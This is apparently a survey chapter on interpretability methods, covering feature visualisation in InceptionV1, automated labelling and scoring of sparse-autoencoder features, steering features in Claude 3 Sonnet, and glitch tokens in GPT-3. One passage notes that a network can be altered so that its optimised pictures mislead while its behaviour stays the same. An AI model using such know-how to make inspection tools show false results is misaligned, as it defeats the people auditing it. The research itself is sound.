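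### Dumbbells with arms

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used the method in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, to check what a classifier had learned about everyday objects. For example, a fork needs a handle and a few tines, but its size and colour don't matter, and a network trained only on labelled photographs may not have learned which features matter. They started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the score for a label, while constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural pictures.

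The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but each also showed part of a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

The picture is fairly good evidence that arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell", since a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels would not produce an arm by itself. The explanation based on the training photographs is a guess, because the post gives no count of dumbbells with and without arms and describes no retraining on different photographs. It also doesn't report how the network labelled a dumbbell on a rack or an arm with an empty hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted the photographer's tags on the horse pictures and also edited the photographs. The dumbbell picture suggests what to count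 and edit, but that work still had to be done.

The scholars of visual media mentioned above did compare their pictures with the training data. They made pictures for the labels of InceptionV3, another image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The picture for "fence" appeared to include people behind the fence, and they found a few such scenes among the 1,300 training photographs with that label. The picture for "sunglasses" contained landscapes, which they first took for deserts. Inspecting the training photographs corrected this misreading, as many were close-ups with the surroundings reflected in the lenses.

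### The units of InceptionV1

Much of the research on feature visualisation concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published pictures for all its channels and showed how a single picture can mislead. For unit 143 in one of the middle layers, the optimised picture showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head.

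To check this, they optimised several pictures at once and added a term that rewards differences between them:

maximise f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) − λ · (similarity between the pictures)

Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from ImageNet broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another unit, the same technique produced pictures of several kinds of ball. However, the pressure to make the pictures different can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

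Pictures optimised to excite unit 55 in a later layer showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the unit further in *Zoom In* and found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They saw no shared property to explain this combination, because the pictures contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car bodies.

Part of the explanation may lie in how the network stores information about cars. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, because the connections spread this information over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. The researchers call this superposition. It lets the network use fewer units, and later layers can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as the two seldom appear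 together. A label such as "dog unit" is therefore incomplete, even if the first optimised picture shows only a dog.

### Telling causes from correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for making artificial pictures, as well as looking at the photographs that activate a unit most, because optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so photographs alone may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or the face. An optimised picture can include one without the other.

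*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), for example, describes unit 379 in an early layer of InceptionV1, which responds to curves. The picture optimised to excite this unit shows a curve and no clock. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only these might call it a clock detector.

The constraints on the optimisation also shape the picture, so Olah and colleagues are not quite right to defend the causal reading by saying that everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. And a pattern that raises the activation in an artificial picture may matter less in a photograph, where many other things affect the unit. The case for the curve unit therefore depends a good deal on other evidence, which the researchers collected in unusual detail.

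Cammarata and colleagues began with photographs from across the unit's whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well, with strong activations for clear curves in the expected orientation and weaker ones for flatter or broken curves. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. The team attributes the remainder partly to subtle curves that he missed. Their evidence is pictures of the preceding layer's contribution, made with feature visualisation, so it is not an independent check.

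The researchers also drew artificial curves with different radii and orientations. Some of these drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, the unit's response fell and a neighbouring unit's rose, so the units together covered all orientations. The drawings also revealed a weakness in the unit, because some barely visible changes to a curve shifted its activation by several standard deviations.

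The weights provide the strongest evidence. The layer before unit 379 contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting one of these to a more sophisticated detector with the same orientation. These weights form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position, and the positive weights form a curve. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. The unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve that line up along an arc and subtracts pieces that point the opposite way. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a network in which researchers set the weights by hand according to this account. The artificial curve units responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals.

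This account comes close to a generative mechanism for one family of units, because it predicts how they will respond to new drawings. Feature visualisation played a useful but limited part. *Visualizing Weights* compares the optimised pictures to the variable names an engineer makes up while working out what an unfamiliar program does. The pictures help a researcher read the network, but the computation is in the weights. Olah and colleagues leave open what many of the smaller weights do and whether the units have a rare second function. Above all, knowing how an early layer detects a curve does not explain why the network later calls a particular photograph a dumbbell.

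### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If an optimised picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting which photographs will activate that unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels throughout InceptionV1. In the first experiment, ten people saw reference pictures for a channel, some that activated it very strongly and others very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either optimised pictures, made with the 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet.

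Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating references. They scored 72 per cent with optimised pictures and 91 per cent with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating picture, the scores were about 64 and 73 per cent. Experts in such networks did no better than lay people. Results were slightly but not significantly better for channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than for random ones.

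The optimised pictures contain useful information. But the test may favour photographs, because people can match one photograph to another by whatever usually appears in them. If the reference photographs for a curve unit show clocks, a person can often answer correctly by choosing the new photograph with a clock, without understanding that the unit responds to the curve. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a unit responds to natural pictures. A reliable correlate may be enough for that, but it doesn't identify what causes the unit to respond.

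Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could tell which parts of an image cause a unit to activate. They made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a unit and covered part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, covering the eye should reduce the activation much more than covering the ear, so someone who knows what the unit responds to should choose correctly.

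The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed data from 50 in each of five groups, which differed in the reference pictures they saw. The two lead researchers also took the test under all five conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference pictures | Crowd workers | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 67–68 | 69 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67 | 73 |
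| A mixture of both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The first row gives a range because the paper's summary and its detailed results differ slightly. All four kinds of reference helped the crowd workers a little, with no statistically significant difference between the four. Rules that ignore the references would have done nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area.

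The supposed advantage of optimised pictures, that they isolate causes, did not show up in a task designed to reveal it. The task has limits, however, because a large square can hide an eye together with half a face, so even a person who knew the exact cause might have trouble choosing. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect, and it varied greatly between units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but they were close to guessing on most. The result shows only what people can learn from the pictures, which may still contain causal information that people fail to use.

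### A different route through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared the network's activations for optimised pictures and for photographs, without relying on human viewers. They reasoned that if an optimised "cat" picture shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units before the last layer as a photograph of a cat does.

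They tested this on the labels of an unmodified InceptionV1. For each layer, they ranked the units by activation for each of two pictures and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They scaled the agreement so that two photographs with the same label, such as two cats, score 1 on average, and two with different labels, such as a cat and an aeroplane, score 0.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, photographs and optimised pictures with the same label scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat had about as little in common with the optimised cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The agreement increased only in the last third. Some of the difference is harmless, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that optimised pictures may differ from photographs in basic respects such as colour and background. But they argue that the middle layers, where units respond to things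 like parts of objects, should show more agreement if the pictures explain how the network processes photographs.

The finding is a good reason not to treat an optimised picture as a typical example of its label, but it is weaker evidence that the picture shows the wrong thing. The comparison covers whole layers, including many units that may have little influence on the score for "cat", and the researchers tested only last-layer units of one network with one method of visualisation. We can't tell from this result whether the picture of a curve for unit 379 is misleading, and the evidence from the weights suggests that it isn't. However, people with access to a network can alter it so that the pictures optimised for its units are misleading, while it responds to photographs almost exactly as before.

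### Two functions with the same maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method based on finding a maximum. A unit's activation is a function of the picture, and the function's maximum gives little information about its other values. For example, two imaginary units might respond to the amount of fur in a picture, x, which ranges from 0 for none to 1 for a picture full of it. Unit A's activation is x, and unit B's is x¹⁰.

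| Amount of fur x | Unit A: x | Unit B: x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their maximum at x = 1 and their minimum at x = 0, so feature visualisation gives the same two pictures for both. But at x = 0.8, unit A is close to its maximum and unit B is close to its minimum. With a power much higher than 10, some pictures give A an activation of almost 1 and B an activation of almost 0. Someone who doesn't know which unit they are looking at can do no better than guess halfway between, and will be wrong by almost 0.5 whichever unit it is.

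The theorem generalises this. It assumes that a researcher knows which pictures produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict the activation for another picture. Whatever method the researcher uses, for every unit there is another with the same two extremes on which the prediction can be wrong by at least half the range between them. The researcher could get the same guarantee without looking at the pictures, by always guessing the midpoint. The limit holds even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network, or that it only rises as the input values rise. In general, the researcher can't even be sure whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function the paper considers, only very simple ones, such as a straight line with a single input, allow reliable prediction.

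The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, and doesn't mean that predictions will usually fail. Participants in Borowski's first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures, so real units are evidently more predictable than the worst case. But the photographs in that experiment came from the extremes of each channel's range, where the theorem matters least. Cammarata and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2020, so they examined photographs that activated the curve unit at every strength.

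### Better constraints and missing concepts

Geirhos and colleagues suggest still using the method to explore a network and form hypotheses, but confirming those hypotheses by other means. For example, the arm in the dumbbell pictures suggested a hypothesis that the blog post did not test, and the picture of the curve suggested one that held up in tests with photographs, drawings and weights.

*VITAL* (2025) tries to improve the pictures by replacing the search for the highest activation. Its method records the activations that a set of real reference photographs cause in each earlier layer, then adjusts the artificial picture until its own activations have a similar distribution. This addresses the complaint that optimised pictures take an unusual route through the network. But because the method makes the picture's activations resemble those of the photographs, that resemblance is no longer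 independent evidence that the picture explains the unit. The choice of reference photographs is also a new assumption.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the question from which picture activates a feature most to how the feature would shift the whole range of natural pictures. Let p(x) be how common a picture x is among natural ones, and s(x) how strongly it activates the feature. They then draw pictures from the distribution

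q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 this is just the distribution of natural pictures, and a larger β shifts it towards strong activation. If β is 1 and two pictures are equally common, one with an activation 2 higher will turn up e², or about 7.4, times as often. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural pictures by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

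Zhou and colleagues also criticise the use of top-activating photographs. A cut-off for "top" tends to select many photographs that barely pass it, and a small change in the cut-off can replace much of the selection. In a simple simulation where both methods had the same average activation, the sharp cut-off's distribution differed from the natural one by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the gradual version. They applied the idea to real pictures by using the activation of features in the vision model DINOv3 to steer a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise.

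In principle, a distribution contains much more information than a maximum. Taking logarithms in the formula gives

s(x) = [ log(q(x) / p(x)) + log Z ] / β

so anyone who knew both distributions completely could work out the activation for every natural picture, up to a constant. In practice, people look at a small number of samples. The diffusion model also supplies much of what they see, which brings back the old difficulty of telling the network's contribution from the generator's.

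All these methods look for things that activate a unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that a unit may also respond to the absence of something. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation. For example, a network can tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel by the presence of features typical of setters, but also by the absence of features typical of spaniels. A unit can encode that absence through a negative weight from a spaniel detector and a positive weight from something else that keeps the unit active.

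Suppose a unit's activation is a − b, where a measures setter features and b measures spaniel features. The picture that maximises the activation will show a setter, with as few spaniel features as possible. Optimising for a unit that computes only a could produce the same picture. To reveal the difference, Hesse and colleagues also optimise a picture to minimise the activation, which for a − b will show spaniel features. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so they minimise the value before this step, while different degrees of suppression can still be distinguished.

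Researchers tried this on a small network they had built by hand, so they knew in advance how it worked. One of its outputs responded to movement from left to right and was suppressed by movement from right to left, like a motion detector proposed for fruit flies. The short image sequences that activated this output most did not reveal the suppression, while those that activated it least showed movement from right to left.

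In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made pictures that produced very low activation, but they did so to show the range of a unit's responses. Hesse and colleagues use such pictures to find out what suppresses a unit, which the maximum cannot show. The theorem still applies to their proposal, because it already assumes that the researcher has both extremes. A picture with some setter features and some spaniel features lies between those extremes, and predicting the unit's response to it requires knowing how strongly each set of features affects the unit.

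## Text examples that excite a unit in a language model

Researchers usually label a unit in a language model by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, too many for people to examine, so other language models now write and score the labels. Researchers use the scores to choose features for further study and to compare different kinds of SAE.

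### How a feature gets a label and a score

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues applied a version of it to SAE features. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded each feature's activations. For each feature, they then showed 40 short passages, with the active tokens highlighted, to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a description. One feature was active in "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

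Researchers score a label by testing how well it predicts the unit's activations on new passages. In OpenAI's simulation method, a model is given only the label and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer simpler tests, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text and a good label should above all separate the passages that activate it from those that don't. In detection, a model uses the label to pick out the activating passages. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. A label that names the right word but omits the context in which that word activates the feature can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection.

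These tests concern what activates a feature and leave out its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. For such cases they propose an intervention score:

S = average of [ log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text) ]

Here a scoring model reads text written with and without steering, then gives the label a probability p. A very strong intervention could force the steered model to repeat one word, which would be easy to label, so the comparison includes only interventions that change that model's predictions by the same amount.

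Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and OpenAI warned that even these describe a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues checked the labels of the best-scored 0.6 per cent of neurons. Neurons were active 64 per cent of the time when their labels implied they would be, and the labels predicted only half of all activations. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that the model used them to represent the concepts in their labels.

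### Why the top ten passages can mislead

A label can fit the strongest activations perfectly and still be wrong. Imagine a unit that responds to instructions, such as "stir well" or "press the red button". Researchers run the model on 1,000 passages from a dataset with many recipes and get these invented results:

| Activation | Passages | About cooking | Giving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
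| 6 to 9 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
| 3 to 6 | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| 0 | 800 | 40 | 20 |

Of the 190 passages in the middle of the unit's activation range, 173 give instructions and only 29 are about cooking. Recipes excite the unit most because they contain little except instructions, so someone who reads only the top ten passages will probably label it "cooking".

The score may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a detection test uses the top ten passages and ten random inactive ones. The label "cooking" correctly classifies all of the active passages and 95 per cent of the inactive ones, so it scores 97.5 per cent on average. "Instructions" scores 98.75 per cent, only slightly better. If the test instead draws its ten active passages at random from all 200 active ones, "cooking" drops to about 57 per cent, close to guessing, while "instructions" still scores about 94 per cent.

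In practice, scoring often has this bias. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers usually test simulations on a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones, because a wider sample would cost more. Labels written from the top passages alone tended to be short and specific but to miss what activated the unit less strongly. Labels written from passages sampled evenly across the range of activation strengths could be too vague to be useful.

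### One neuron, four datasets

If the researchers in the example had used software manuals, they might have labelled the same unit "computers". In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this problem in BERT, the language model in the earlier example of the actor and the judge. From each of four datasets, they took the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, and they looked for a pattern in each group. For neuron 221, the pattern changed with the dataset. Anyone who had used only one dataset would have concluded that the neuron stood for a single, simple concept.

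One of three proposed explanations is that each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to something complicated, a dataset may include only one kind of sentence that activates it strongly, and the label will then describe the dataset as much as the neuron.

Another explanation is the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together there, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction are often neighbours and may share a subject even if the model doesn't use that direction. The third explanation is human error, since people who expect a pattern can find one in almost any ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore compared their results with the patterns they could find in the top sentences for random directions and in randomly chosen sentences.

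Using several datasets helps with the first problem but not with the other two. Replacing neurons with SAE features doesn't remove the risk either, because a feature is a mixture of neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion with such mixtures. Neuron 221 may well still encode something, but a description based on one dataset is too simple.

The choice of text still matters for SAEs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time from two language models while varying the dataset, the random sample of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the sample alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. In most tests, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another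 about as much as two random choices of ten from 250 would, which is 0.4 features on average.

The average scores were much steadier, so reporting only averages would hide this problem. Some differences between datasets may be real, since a feature for programming terms should score higher on code than on Wikipedia. But the rankings also differed between two general collections of web text, and specialisation is unlikely to explain that. A high score is therefore a poor reason to single out one feature among thousands.

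### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Average label scores can also fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in another they used the model as it was before training. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

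In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks. In a control, a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word looked different each time it occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. A token normally enters the network as the same list of numbers every time it appears. Random weights scramble that list consistently, so an SAE can still learn to recognise the token. In one untrained model, a feature was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and Asics shoes. A label that named the word would predict these activations well and rightly score highly, even though the network has learned nothing about coaches or shoes. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present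 in the text, or that they may strengthen it or add structure of their own. They found some evidence for both ideas in small simulations and leave open which matters more.

Another measure did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has H = 0. If its activation were spread equally over eight tokens, H would be 3 with logarithms to base 2. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Some features in the trained models combined a high H with a high score, so one label correctly described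 their response to many different words.

Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing scores unreliable for individual features, but this is less of a problem here because Heap and colleagues compared averages and saw much the same pattern with detection. The similarity between scores with and without training was weaker in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found clearly better scores after training.

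A good average score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something a model learned. The experiment doesn't show that trained and random networks contain equally meaningful features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. Researchers need evidence other than the score to find out whether a feature matters to a trained model.

### A bridge and a programming error in Claude 3 Sonnet

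The strongest evidence that some features are meaningful comes from steering. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

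The researchers checked the Golden Gate Bridge label across the feature's full range, not only at its strongest activations. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the label fitted about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations fitted well, but weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the label on passages where the feature was active, but they steered the model in a conversation where it was not. The steering result therefore confirmed a prediction about new text, which the top-activating passages alone could not have done.

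A feature for errors in code passed a more demanding series of tests. The researchers first noticed it in a short Python program in which someone had typed "rihgt" instead of "right". They then tried other explanations:

- A feature for Python would not respond to the same mistake in other programming languages, but this one did in both C and Scheme.
- A feature for spelling mistakes would respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, and this one did not.
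- A feature for misspelt code would ignore a correctly spelt attempt to divide by zero, but this one responded to it.

Steering the feature changed Claude's output in both directions. With the feature fixed at three times its maximum, Claude responded to correct code with a false error message. With the feature at a strongly negative value, it responded to the faulty program with the output a correct version would have produced. In a variant of the second test, it also rewrote the code without the mistake, though this depended on the exact prompt.

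Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when "bar" performed addition, but not when it performed multiplication. It even responded when "bar" called another function that added. The researchers then gave Claude a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and fixed the feature at five times its maximum. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

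A feature that detected only the plus sign would not distinguish these functions so well, and a random direction would be unlikely to produce such specific mistakes. The labels therefore capture something about how Claude uses these features. But the researchers chose the examples for their clear or interesting behaviour, and values several times above the normal maximum do not occur in ordinary use. The tests also do not show how Claude works out that a function adds, or what later layers do with the result.

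Generalising from these examples to the whole list is harder. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that the features' labels predicted activations better on average. Random sampling avoids the bias of choosing the best examples, but the comparison relies on the kind of score that Heap and colleagues later found to be similar for random and trained networks. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to check whether it reflects the model's computations.

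### Learned features against random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly how much SAEs gain from learning their features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The first version had feature directions fixed at random values. In the second, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random and fixed, apart from an adjustable threshold. The third started with random directions and could change them only slightly.

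The third version did almost as well as the ordinary SAEs. It accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, against 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE of the same design, and its labels scored about 0.87 against 0.90. It also matched ordinary SAEs in a test of editing facts, which replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

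These results are less damaging than they sound, because the third version could still learn quite a lot by changing its directions "slightly". Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. A direction that turns 37 degrees towards a useful target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that target.

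The strictly random versions are a better test of what learning adds, and they did worse on several measures. With fixed directions, the SAE accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation. In the editing test it scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. With fixed activation patterns, only about 30 per cent of features had a label score above 0.7. But fixed random directions scored the same as learned ones, 0.70, at recognising a concept, such as the subject of a news article, from a single feature. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

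Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many of them an SAE found. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. Yet three of the four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well while missing most of the directions that generated it.

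Ordinary units may also be closer to SAE features in interpretability than the Claude comparison suggests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. Key-value memories are parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models, so researchers can study them without training an SAE.

None of this overturns the steering results for Claude. The editing test changes a selected group of features at once, so its result for random directions doesn't imply that one random direction could make a model mistake multiplication for addition. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves, and van der Ben and colleagues also leave open whether SAEs are useful. The code-error feature is supported by examples chosen to rule out other labels and by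 steering in both directions, whereas most of the other features in such lists have only a label and a score.

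## Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Feature visualisation is harder with text than with images because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) developed a method for text in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, and in the process found a set of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not repeat and sometimes answered with insults. The cause of these failures is fairly well established, but the reason for each particular reply is not.

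### Optimising a prompt

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers. Because these numbers can change gradually, Rumbelow and Watkins could start with an arbitrary prompt and adjust its embeddings to make a chosen next word more probable. Most lists of numbers don't correspond to any token, so they also kept the embeddings close to those of real tokens.

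The resulting prompts seldom read like ordinary text. One reader used the method on a paragraph about COVID-19, letting it change only a few tokens. With "Majesty" and "74" inserted in odd places, the model gave "74" a probability of over 99.5 per cent as the next token. Like an optimised picture, such a prompt shows something that raises a score, but it may not be anything a person would write.

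Prompt optimisation works better if related tokens have similar embeddings. To check whether they do, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). The optimised prompts had not revealed these tokens. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that shares GPT-3's vocabulary, they were among the closest to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) gives a distance of 0.063 for " SolidGoldMagikarp", against an average of 1.003.

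### Insults, evasions and wrong words

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", it treated the string as the word "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It managed all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced the list to 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, while the other 133 were stranger. ChatGPT turned one of the confused tokens, "ignty", into "sovereignty", which is almost the only word that contains it.

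GPT-3 sometimes evaded requests to repeat a token by replying "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana." ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 could also give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors affected which one was selected.

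OpenAI changed ChatGPT in February 2023 so that it handled these strings normally, but similar tokens have turned up in many later models.

### A vocabulary made from other text

Before training a language model, developers build a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the combined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The old tokens stay in the vocabulary after each merge.

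Suppose the text for the tokeniser consists of the username "zed" 60 times, "red" 30 times and "rat" 20 times. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Most common pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + d | 90 | ed |
| 2 | z + ed | 60 | zed |
| 3 | r + ed | 30 | red |

The developers stop there and train the model on other text, which contains "red" and "rat" thousands of times but never mentions the user. The token "zed" therefore never occurs in training. Neither does "ed", because every "ed" in the new text is part of "red", which has its own token. Both stay in the vocabulary, so anyone who types "zed" gives the model a token it was never trained on.

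GPT-3's vocabulary contains leftovers of both kinds. It has " SolidGoldMagikarp" as well as the fragment "GoldMagikarp", and " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan". Several of the complete names belong to members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting one number at a time. Readers of the original post worked out that the most active members had written tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Their usernames were common enough in Reddit data to become tokens, but the comments were obvious candidates for removal from a model's training text. One of these members, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The tokeniser has a token for " davidjl", which GPT-4 read as "jndl" or "JDL".

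We can only infer that the comments were removed, because OpenAI has not published the training text for either the tokeniser or GPT-3. The nearest substitute is OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports that most known glitch tokens, as these tokens are now called, are rare or absent there. But the list of glitch tokens also includes ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in references copied from Wikipedia. The catalogue's explanation is that a token can be common and still tell the model little about what comes next, so the model learns to give it less attention. If so, counting how often each token occurs will miss some glitch tokens.

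### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens without the training data. It relies on the fact that a model uses embeddings twice. The input embedding represents a token that the model reads. To choose the next token, the model compares its final activity h with every token's output embedding e:

score(token) = h · e

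The token with the highest score is the most probable. Models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, use the same list of numbers for a token's input and output embeddings, while untied models, such as GPT-J, use separate lists.

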